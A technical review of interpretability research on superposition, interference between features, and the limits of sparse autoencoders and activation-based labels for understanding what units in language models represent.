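In practice, features that almost always co-occur are nearly as hard to separate as features that always do. If 99.9 percent of French texts had accented letters, a collection with 1,000 French texts would contain about one without them, and a single labelling error would look the same.

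Overlapping directions can also make an activation ambiguous when features do occur separately. Barez and colleagues note that if directions overlap strongly, different sparse combinations of features can produce the same activations. For example, suppose feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (0, 1), and C has (0.71, 0.71). The activations (1, 1) could mean that A and B are both present with value 1, or that only C is present with a value of about 1.41. A method that minimizes the number of active features would choose C, even if A and B were actually present. Barez and colleagues think that strong overlaps are probably unavoidable in large language models, partly because their features are correlated.

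### How correlated features arrange themselves

How much interference a unit gets depends on which features overlap with its own, and the overlaps that training produces aren't random. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested this with sets of correlated features, which were all active or all inactive together, though their strengths varied independently. It also used anticorrelated sets, in which at most one feature was active at a time.

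When there was enough room, the trained networks gave correlated features directions at right angles. With less room, they placed the directions close together, so that any interference was positive. With still less room, they merged the features, so that for two features a and b the network stored only (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference between them. Anticorrelated features tended to get opposing directions instead, which do no harm if the features never occur together.

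In one experiment, a network represented three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon, with the two members of each pair next to each other. As the features became less sparse, each pair gradually merged into one direction. The features in a merged pair can't be separated by looking at the network's activations, even if one is much stronger than the other in some inputs.

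In larger networks with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were nearly at right angles, although the whole layer was in superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) report a related pattern in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They used two sets of 100 features and never activated features from both sets on the same input. Connections between the sets varied more in strength than connections within a set, and some were strongly negative. In both experiments, the largest overlaps were between features that did not occur together, where overlap would cause little error.

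*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of interference between features. *Incidental interference* is overlap between features that rarely co-occur, while *structural interference* arises because the concepts are related. In its example, a model represents "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The three hand signs interfere with one another, as do the two sides of the coin, but the hand signs don't interfere with the coin.

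Real text is more complicated because its features are correlated to many different degrees. In experiments with common words from Wikipedia, Prieto and colleagues found that related words clustered when the network had only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when training included *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. Sharing directions reduces this penalty. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length one requires a total squared length of 10,000, while the best linear compression into 1,000 dimensions requires only 1,000.

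These experiments also show that testing one feature at a time can make a reading look less selective than it is. The network reconstructed "Beatles" with an R² near zero when it was the only word in the input, but with an R² above 0.5 on real passages. Other words in the passage, such as the band members' surnames, contributed to the reading for "Beatles" and improved its reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contained it. A negative constant and a ReLU suppressed false readings when similar words appeared without "Beatles".

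Such a reading works as a detector for "Beatles" on typical text, but much of its value comes from words that accompany "Beatles", so it is hard to say what it detects. Here the network itself relies on a correlation, so interference and correlation can't be treated as entirely separate problems.

A researcher also cannot infer from the arrangement of directions alone that the features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to output the direction of one US city relative to another, such as north-west. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network had no correlations between cities to learn from. The cities' positions in activation space still formed a map of the country, because the network had to represent their coordinates to do the task.

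### Interference in trained models

Researchers don't know a language model's features in advance, so they mostly measure interference in the connections between parts of the network instead. The strength of such a connection, called a *virtual weight*, is the dot product of the vector that one part adds to the residual stream and the vector that another part reads. Because there are far more parts than dimensions, many of these vectors overlap, which connects unrelated parts. Olah and colleagues call a connection that is useless or harmful to the model an *interference weight*.

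Their 2025 note demonstrates interference weights only in toy models, and they ask readers to treat its claims with low confidence. In one experiment, they trained two networks from different random starting points to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful connections were positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Anthropic had seen a similar pattern in one-layer language models, which suggested that those models contain interference weights too. In a more complex toy model, useful and interfering connections were often equally strong, so discarding weak connections would not remove the interference.

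In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then found interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP block with a *transcoder*, a network that imitates the block using sparse latents, and calculated about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs.

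The clearest example is the token "IN", which occurs in words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE". Its strongest direct connection to an output raises the score of "utions" as the next token. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of connections: *effectiveness*, which is how much a connection changes the model's predictions, and *helpfulness*, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it. They measured effectiveness for every connection but helpfulness only for samples, because it takes a lot of computation. Strong connections could be helpful, harmful or irrelevant. For a latent that responds to the ends of French words, the strongest connections were to Arabic tokens and were irrelevant or harmful. A latent that responds to Chinese text had its strongest connections to parts of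 Chinese characters, and these were helpful.

Removing the least effective 70 percent of the network's virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, compared with a loss of about 3.33 at the end of training. Removing 85 percent raised it by less than 0.1 nats. Turner and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that many connections in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they joined were never active together.

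This is good evidence that interference exists in a trained language model. The "IN" example is particularly good evidence because it involves only tokens, so it doesn't depend on whether the transcoder found the right features. But the evidence is about connections, and it doesn't show how often cross-talk makes a unit fire on the wrong input.

Costa and Tolooshams come closer to measuring cross-talk between units. They trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 latents, about 40 of them active at a time, on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M. In the standard design, where a latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ, interactions between latents made up roughly 40 to 50 percent of the average squared length of the reconstructed activations. Positive and negative interactions partly cancelled, so their net contribution was about 15 to 25 percent.

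These figures describe the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which may not match the language model's own features. A large interaction also isn't necessarily an error, since two overlapping latents may together reconstruct the activations correctly. For pairs that were often strongly active together, the latents' decoder directions tended to overlap, but each latent's encoder direction was nearly orthogonal to the other's decoder direction. One latent can therefore have fairly little effect on the other's activation even when the two appear to interfere strongly.

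### Does training suppress interference?

This suggests an objection to the chess example. Training reduces errors, so if tournaments and Russian names often made a chess unit fire wrongly, and this harmed predictions, training should change the weights until the unit stopped misfiring. A calculation that assumes arbitrary overlaps would then exaggerate the problem.

Several results support the objection. Costa and Tolooshams proved for a simplified sparse autoencoder that when two latents are active on the same input, a small training step tends to move their directions towards a right angle. In their experiments, the total overlap among latents rose during training, but effective interference fell from its peak. The remaining overlap must have been mostly between latents that were rarely or only weakly active together.

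Turner and colleagues found that networks can also tolerate an interference weight if other parts of the network counteract it. The connection from "IN" to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of that token's most effective connections, because other paths lowered the score of "utions". Across the model, the connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful. Within each type of connection, the largest helpful effect in the sample was at least ten times the largest harmful one.

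But training can suppress interference only to the extent that it affects the training loss. Turner and colleagues found a mix of helpful and harmful connections among those with moderate effects. They suggest that training puts little pressure on connections that barely affect the output. A combination of features that is rare in training could therefore still cause large errors when it occurs. Interference that helps on typical text may also stop helping when the usual correlations change.

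*Toy Models of Superposition* tested inputs designed to exploit interference, where small changes to many features can add up to a large change in the reading of one feature. As superposition formed, the network's vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled, closely tracking the number of features per dimension. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it required unrealistically large attacks. The paper is cautious about how far this explains attacks on real networks, for which there are other good explanations.

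Suppression makes the unit itself more selective if training separates the directions of features that occur together. If later layers only cancel the effect of a false firing, the model's predictions may be fine, but the unit still fires on reports about Russian tennis players, and anyone who reads that activation as a sign of chess will be wrong.

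## Whether features learned by sparse autoencoders keep a single meaning

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to undo superposition, hoping that each latent will respond to only one feature. Whether this happens depends on the training objective, which rewards something slightly different from each latent having a single meaning.

### Why a sparsity penalty should separate features

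In the standard design, an SAE computes

z = ReLU(Wₑ(h − b_d) + bₑ), and then ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here Wₑ and W_d are the weights of the encoder and decoder, and b_d and bₑ are constants. Each column of W_d is the direction that one latent adds. Training balances reconstruction error against the sparsity penalty, Σᵢ |zᵢ|.

The decoder directions usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise, training could lower the sparsity penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, which would not make the activations any sparser.

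Suppose a layer stores "French" along (1, 0) and "dog" along (0, 1). One sparse autoencoder has a latent for each of these directions. Another has three latents, along the mixed directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both can reconstruct every input exactly, so their training losses differ only in the sparsity penalty.

| Features present | Penalty with separate latents | Penalty with mixed latents |
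| --- | --- | --- |
| French | 1 | 1.41 |
| Dog | 1 | 1.41 |
| French and dog | 2 | 1.41 |

If each feature is present in 5 percent of texts, independently of the other, the average penalty is 0.10 for the separate latents and about 0.14 for the mixed ones. The separate latents have the lower penalty because the features rarely occur together.

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder rewards having few latents active on each input, which often leads to one feature per latent, but not always. For example, if one latent represents French and another represents dogs, the best solution under this objective is to keep both and add a third for French texts about dogs, which lowers the penalty on those texts from 2 to 1.41.

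### "Towards Monosemanticity"

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They had first tried to prevent superposition by training language models with sparse activations, in some cases allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, but the neurons in those models still combined unrelated features.

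In one example, four equally common features each predict a different next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.69, so training to predict text favours the polysemantic neuron. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations rather than predict tokens, so its training doesn't create this particular incentive.

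They trained their main SAE, which had 4,096 latents, on 8 billion activation vectors. They set aside 168 latents that never fired on 100 million examples and 292 that almost never did, leaving 3,636.

"Towards Monosemanticity" tested whether latents were specific to features that a program could detect, such as Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens on which one latent fired. That share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25 percent when the latent was barely active to 98 percent when its activation was above 5. Even 25 percent is almost 200 times the base rate, but looking only at top-activating examples would have made the latent seem more specific than it was. The latent also missed some Arabic text, including several instances of the prefix "al-" ("the"), on which a different Arabic latent fired. The neuron with the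 most similar activations to the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

Bricken and colleagues picked these cases because they were easy to check. For a fairer comparison, one of them scored latents and neurons without knowing which was which. They divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals, and the rater gave separate scores to 412 intervals from 162 units. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, though these scores come from one rater and one small model. The latents' stronger activations fitted their descriptions better than the weaker ones did, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that some polysemanticity may remain at low activations.

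As a control, the researchers shuffled the transformer's weights and trained another SAE on the result. Many of the new SAE's latents responded to single tokens, and they found the others hard to interpret. The original latents therefore reflect something the transformer had learned, not just patterns in the text.

### Absorption

Because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained to keep few latents active, a latent that otherwise has one clear meaning can fail to activate on some inputs that fit that meaning. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with four features whose directions were at right angles, so there was no superposition to undo. One feature was present on 25 percent of inputs and the other three on 5 percent each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly.

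The researchers then changed one thing. One of the rarer features now occurred only when the common feature did, though still on 5 percent of inputs. This is like the relation between "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". The SAE could represent these two features in two ways:

| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents ("S", "short") | Absorption ("S", "short") |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
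| Doesn't start with S | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Starts with S, but isn't "short" | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Average penalty | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Absorption works as follows:

1. The decoder direction of the "short" latent becomes the sum of the "short" and "starts with S" directions.
2. On the word "short", this latent therefore supplies both directions by itself.
3. The encoder of the "S" latent subtracts the "short" feature from its reading, so the reading on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0 and the latent doesn't fire.
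4. The reconstruction is still perfect, but only one latent is active instead of two.

Chanin and colleagues found that their SAE learned this second solution. They also proved that, in this setting, the penalty falls steadily as the "short" latent includes more of the "S" direction. In their proof, the combined direction can be longer than one. If its length were fixed at one, the "short" latent would need an activation of 1.41, and the average penalty would be about 0.27, still below 0.30.

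The "S" latent fires only on words that start with S, but it misses 20 percent of them. Its top-activating examples would not reveal these misses.

Absorption can occur even if the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5 percent of cases, absorption was only partial, and the general latent's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both features were present.

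The example of "short" comes from a real SAE, trained on layer 3 of the language model Gemma-2-2B. One latent seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A different latent does, and its direction includes a "starts with S" component. This component is about a fifth as large as in the main latent's direction, but the second latent fires about five times as strongly, so the component contributes a similar amount. Ablating the second latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. The ablation had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent beforehand.

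Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had trained. They measured the share of tokens for which a linear probe identifies the first letter, but the letter's own latents are inactive and a single other latent takes over. According to Shi and colleagues, this rate averaged about 35 percent and was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Chanin and colleagues consider the measure conservative because it misses partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. Shi and colleagues point out that it relies on hand-set thresholds, has no estimate of false positives, and covers only first letters. The existence of absorption is well established, but how common it is for other features is unclear.

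### Splitting and hedging

A wider SAE may also *split* one latent into several narrower ones. With 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three, one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. Each of these latents can still have a single meaning, so splitting is a different problem from polysemanticity. Splitting makes it hard to say which size of SAE has found the network's own features.

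Bricken and colleagues suspect that wider SAEs reveal finer distinctions that the network really makes. The base64 latents give some support for this. The latent for digits raises the scores of digits much less than the latent for letters does, which fits the tokenization because two adjacent digits would normally form one token. But the objective can also reward splitting when there are no finer distinctions to find. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data come from only two clusters, yet a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary with two.

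An SAE with too few latents has the opposite problem, which researchers call *hedging*. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the two features in the absorption example, with no constants and no sparsity penalty. If the latent's direction is purely "starts with S", the average squared error is 0.050. If the direction is about (0.97, 0.23), which includes some of "short", the error falls to 0.038. Because the two features are correlated and "short" has no latent of its own, this latent partly represents "short", which its label would leave out.

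Making an SAE wider reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption, so no width clearly avoids both. The number of active latents per input also matters. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which setting it too low mixed correlated features and setting it too high produced other mixtures. They also caution that a merged latent may describe the network correctly, because the network itself may have merged correlated features, as the toy models of superposition did.

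### Other sizes and other seeds

If latents were the network's basic units, SAEs of different sizes should find the same ones. Shi and colleagues review a test in which Leask and colleagues trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a larger one with 49,152 latents. The small SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in those directions, using about four of its 2,304 latents for each. Chanin and colleagues mention an earlier example in which this method split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Training an SAE to use fewer active latents would be expected to produce compound latents like this one, but the test doesn't show whether the network itself uses the compound or its parts.

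The random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights, can also change the result. Leask and colleagues trained two SAEs of the same size from different seeds. For 94 percent of the latents in one, the other had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). Random directions would almost never be this close, but 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°, so many of these pairs could have differed noticeably.

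Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that reappeared across SAEs trained with different random seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The latents that didn't reappear mostly responded to rare surface patterns and had little effect individually. But they lay in subspaces that did reappear, which suggests that different runs represented the same information along different axes. A description of one such latent may therefore not apply to any latent in another run, even if both SAEs have captured the same information.

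### Are latents more selective than the units they replace?

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAE latents with the original coordinates of a layer's output. For each category of text or word, they selected the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured how many were shared by all the categories. For parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B, the categories shared about 38 percent of the selected original units and about 18 percent of the selected latents.

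They also measured how well each unit's activations separate k categories:

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the distributions of a unit's activations differ between categories. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The averages for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Categories | Original coordinates | About 16,000 latents | About 65,000 latents |
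| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| News topics | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Emotions | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Named entities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The latents score higher on every dataset, but the comparison overstates their advantage for two reasons. The original coordinates are a weak baseline, because no axis in the residual stream has special status. The researchers also give a unit a perfect score whenever only one category activates it, so a latent that fired on a single article would score 1, even though one firing is almost no evidence of what it detects.

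A high D also doesn't mean that a unit has a single meaning. A unit that always outputs 1 on sports stories and 2 on business stories would separate the two perfectly while responding to both. Fereidouni and colleagues accept such a unit as arguably monosemantic, but it could be polysemantic under the usual definition.

Attempts to remove a category from the model suggest that latents still have more than one meaning. Setting a category's latents to zero worked better than using the original coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons. When each activation was instead reduced according to how typical it was of the category, the latents did better in 38 of 40. Much of their advantage therefore depended on treating different activations of the same latent differently.

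Standard SAE measures can also miss confusion between a word's senses. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* that reconstruction error and sparsity don't measure whether latents capture meaning. This matters because some latents appear to track a word's form.

### SAEs with nearly random directions

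A high score is good evidence only if a bad SAE would score lower. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this first on artificial data, where they knew the true features. They represented 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each. They counted a feature as recovered if the cosine similarity between its direction and some latent's direction was above 0.8.

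When all features were equally common, TopK sparse autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in real models, all four types explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

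For real activations, mainly from Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues handicapped the SAEs in three ways. They fixed the encoder at its random starting weights, fixed the decoder at its random starting weights, or let each decoder direction move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. The handicapped SAEs came close to normal ones on several measures:

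| Measure | Normal SAE | Handicapped SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predicting activity from written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of classifying texts with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Chance explains some of the matches between latents and categories. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match almost any category, just as the best of 4,096 random units can look like a sentiment detector.

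But the limit of 0.8 allows more learning than "nearly random" suggests. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it and stay within the limit, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. When the decoder directions were completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Even then, the encoder could learn when each latent should fire.

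Other tests separate trained from untrained networks more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs for a transformer that had learned chess from records of moves. These SAEs scored 0.48 on a measure of how well single latents classify properties of the board, compared with 0.11 for SAEs on an untrained transformer. Linear probes scored 0.98, so the SAEs captured some of the transformer's information about the board but missed much of it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs themselves. Their results still weaken any argument that latents must be the network's features because their descriptions score well.

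### What an adjective changes

If a latent means "shovel", it should fire on a yellow shovel too. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this idea on whole sets of latents. They built 200 sequences of phrases by adding as many as five adjectives to a noun, each in a sentence such as "This is a yellow shovel". They compared the latents active on the noun itself before and after adding adjectives. If latents were additive, the noun would keep all its original latents and gain some new ones.

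Instead, 20 to 60 percent of the original latents typically stopped firing, and the share rose with the number of adjectives. The pattern was broadly similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Sufficiently wide SAEs had behaved almost as expected in a toy model with known features, so the failure isn't inherent in the method.

Absorption could explain some of these losses, if a latent for yellow tools replaced one for tools in general. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern. Bolik and colleagues also found that many of the lost latents, roughly 60 percent in the middle layers, had been active at an earlier layer. At the noun, most of these were close to zero before the activation function rather than strongly negative. The network may therefore have used the information earlier and no longer stored it there.

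Some of the lost latents may not have represented the noun's meaning. In "This is a shovel", the noun follows "a" and is the fourth word. In "This is a yellow shovel", it follows "yellow" and is the fifth. A latent that consistently tracked the previous word or the position in the sentence would therefore stop firing. The study shows that the set of active latents isn't a stable list of an object's properties, but it doesn't show that each lost latent changed its meaning.

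### Latents that are active much of the time

Some latents fire on a large share of tokens, even though SAEs are meant to produce sparse codes. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) examined latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. They removed the subspace of these dense latents from a layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, and it learned very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense ones as before. The dense latents therefore come from something in the activations and not merely from the training procedure.

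Several kinds of dense latents have an identifiable function. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. Another group affects how uncertain the model's predictions are. Ablating some of its members changed the spread of the output probabilities much more than ablating random latents did. This information is relevant to nearly every token, so there is no reason for it to be sparse.

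Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. In the middle layers, some of these pairs seem to change meaning between texts, representing whichever two topics the current text contains. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along these directions and asked a language model to judge which latent the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge found only 2 to 5 percent of cases unclear when it saw examples from the same text, but 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may instead represent some abstract property that nobody has managed to describe. But if their preferred explanation is right, such a latent consistently marks the current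 topic, and that topic changes from text to text.

### Newer training methods

Several newer designs are meant to change what training rewards. Matryoshka SAEs are trained so that the first few latents give a reasonable reconstruction on their own, as does a larger group that includes them, and so on. This favors solutions in which general latents keep firing when more specific ones are available. In a benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, widening the SAE from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse in every design except Matryoshka. But Matryoshka was among the types that recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

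In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) observe that a latent reliably learns a single feature when it fires about as often as that feature occurs. Their training method therefore adjusts each latent's bias term to control how often it fires. They prove that one version recovers all the features if the data follow their statistical model, and report that a practical variant outperformed other methods on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. The proof is an advance on methods without a guarantee, but it's hard to know how closely a language model's activations follow the statistical model.

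Better benchmark scores alone can't establish whether SAE features keep a single meaning, because some benchmarks are faulty. Chanin's audit, which Shi and colleagues also review, included a dictionary with a quarter of an artificial dataset's true features and exactly correct activations. On one standard measure, 11 of 35 trained SAEs ranked above it.

### What a label allows one to infer

People who use an SAE mostly see short labels for its latents, such as "Arabic script" or "starts with S". If the label is accurate, a strong activation is good evidence that the feature is present. A weak activation is less reliable, as the 25 percent figure for the barely active Arabic script latent shows. An inactive latent is weaker evidence still that the feature is absent. In the absorption example, when the "S" latent is inactive, one in 16 inputs starts with S, and all of those are the word "short".

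A latent used as an alarm, for instance for biased or deceptive behaviour, could fail consistently on one kind of case. When the feature is known in advance, searching for it directly often works better. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison in which simple supervised methods detected 500 concepts better than SAE latents did. The advantage of an SAE is that it can suggest features nobody thought to look for.

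A label based on what activates a latent also doesn't fully describe what the latent adds to the reconstruction. The latent labelled "short" carries part of "starts with S", so removing it to study the word's meaning would also impair the model's ability to spell the word.

A label from one SAE does not automatically carry over to another, since an SAE with a different width or seed may divide the same information differently. The network may also represent chess even if no latent is labeled "chess". In the artificial data with rare features, even the best SAE missed more than half of the features.

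## Testing what makes a unit fire

A label such as "Arabic script" can stand for claims of very different strength. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a feature:

| Level | Claim |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Representation | The activations statistically encode the feature, so some decoder estimates it better with them than without them. |
| 2. Accessibility | A decoder of a stated type recovers the feature's value to within a stated tolerance. |
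| 3. Identification | The direction found is the feature's own direction, apart from sign and scale. |
| 4. Functional substitution | Replacing the activations with a reconstruction leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. |
| 5. Causal deployment | Intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts counterfactuals it was not fitted to, both inside the network and in its behaviour. |

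A claim at one level doesn't establish the next. For example, a decoder may recover a feature's value even though the data fit many different sets of feature directions (level 2 without level 3). Similarly, a reconstruction may preserve the network's behaviour without reproducing how the network computes it (level 4 without level 6).

Tests that vary the input and record a unit's activation can establish claims at the first two levels. They can provide evidence against a level 3 claim but can't prove one. In the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", the reading along (1, −0.75) tracks "cat" perfectly, but the network stores "cat" along (1, 0), so no test of the reading alone would reveal the storage direction. Levels 4 and 5 require changing the activations themselves. Level 6 requires many kinds of predictions, including how a unit's activation will change when the input is edited.

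### Why the top examples mislead

Researchers usually start by running a large text corpus through the network and reading the passages that activate the unit most. If a unit fires on 100,000 tokens in the corpus, the top 20 make up 0.02 percent of its firings. These top examples leave out weaker firings, inputs that fit the apparent pattern but don't activate the unit, and any kind of text missing from the corpus.

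Some researchers instead use optimisation to construct the input that activates a unit most. The result can be unlike anything the unit normally responds to. Leavitt and Morcos describe an example from Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random static but the optimal image is a plain grey square. This can happen if the neuron's activation reflects how probable an image is as static. The most probable image has every pixel at its average value, which is grey, but real static is almost never close to that. With 10,000 pixels that each vary by a standard deviation of 1, a typical image is at a distance of about 100 from the grey one, and almost none are closer than 95.

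### The BERT illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration that using only one dataset can mislead. It describes neuron 221 in BERT, an early transformer language model. The sentences that most activated this neuron seemed to share one concept when they came from questions on the website Quora, a different one when they came from Wikipedia, and a third when they came from BookCorpus, a collection of novels. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have concluded that the neuron had a single clear meaning.

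The same illusion arose for linear combinations of activations, which measure activity along other directions in activation space. If directions that don't line up with any neuron also have top examples with a common theme, finding such a theme for a neuron is only weak evidence that the neuron is special.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to two causes. Each corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Suppose a direction has a reading of 0.9 on song lyrics, 0.7 on accounts of battles and 0.5 on questions about cooking. In a corpus with all three, the ten sentences with the highest readings would all be lyrics. In an encyclopedia without lyrics, they would be accounts of battles, and on a question website with neither, they would be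 questions about cooking. Each list would look uniform, although the direction is the same.

Later work found a similar dependence on the dataset in other models. Of the two neurons that seemed to detect JavaScript on general text, for instance, only one did so on a collection of code. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately written descriptions predicted the activations of sparse autoencoder latents on four corpora. The ten latents with the best descriptions on one corpus were mostly not the best on another. Some difference is expected, since a latent for code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the top ten also showed no reliable overlap between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text. The overlap was 0.68 times what chance would give, but with about 250 latents, chance gives an average overlap of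 only 0.4 latents, so the low figure is not evidence that the corpora disagreed systematically.

### Choosing inputs that could prove a description wrong

The simplest remedy is to sample a unit's whole range of activations. A researcher divides the range into intervals, draws the same number of passages from each, and checks how many fit the description. This catches descriptions that hold only for the strongest activations. Suppose a unit fires on 10,000 passages, and chess is the subject of 98 percent of the 500 strongest but only 25 percent of the other 9,500. A researcher who looked only at the top 20 would take the unit for a nearly perfect chess detector, though its precision over all firings is about 29 percent. Getting this figure requires weighting each interval by its number of passages, since a plain average would give about 62 percent. For a gated neuron, the range includes the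 negative activations too.

Repeating the test on other datasets catches descriptions that hold for only one corpus. The stricter method is to write a description from one corpus and use it, unrevised, to predict activations on another. Writing a new description for each corpus shows whether the unit's apparent meaning changes, but each description then has to fit only the corpus it was written from.

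Neither method finds much text that is related to the supposed feature but lacks it. *Near-miss negatives* are inputs chosen to meet this description. For a unit labelled "chess", they could be passages about draughts or Russian athletes. They show when a unit responds to a correlated feature instead of the one in its description.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied this idea to latents that seemed to represent reasoning. Written-out reasoning contains many words such as "wait" and "but", so a latent that detects those words would also be more active on reasoning than on other text. The test had three steps:

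1. They selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning and other text.
2. For each latent, they found the tokens and short phrases in the reasoning text on which it was most active.
3. They inserted a few of these into text without any reasoning and measured how much the latent's activation rose.

Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 percent of the latents became active after the insertions. For the rest, a language model searched for counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning texts that activated the latents, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that kept the meaning but lowered the activation. No latent passed all the tests.

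This is strong evidence that the selection in the first step often finds words associated with reasoning. The search results are harder to interpret, because a thorough search will find counterexamples for almost any imperfect detector, and one counterexample doesn't show how often the detector fails. Ma and colleagues' criteria also apply to single latents, so a network could fail them even if it passes information about reasoning through many units together.

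Ma and colleagues used each text both with and without the inserted words, so they were also using *minimal pairs*, which are pairs of inputs that differ in one property. Minimal pairs can separate features that nearly always occur together in natural text. In the earlier example of a unit that responds to accented letters, only 3.8 percent of the texts could distinguish "accented letters" from "French". A researcher could take 100 French texts with accents and remove the accents. The unit would fire on all 100 before the change and none after, while a French detector should keep firing.

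An edit rarely changes only one property. Removing the accents from "été" misspells it and may split it into different tokens, so even a unit that does detect French might respond less. A second edit of the same size, such as misspelling some unaccented words, would show how much of the drop comes from the misspelling. When two properties are in question, a researcher can vary each separately, as in the two-by-two comparison of words and senses.

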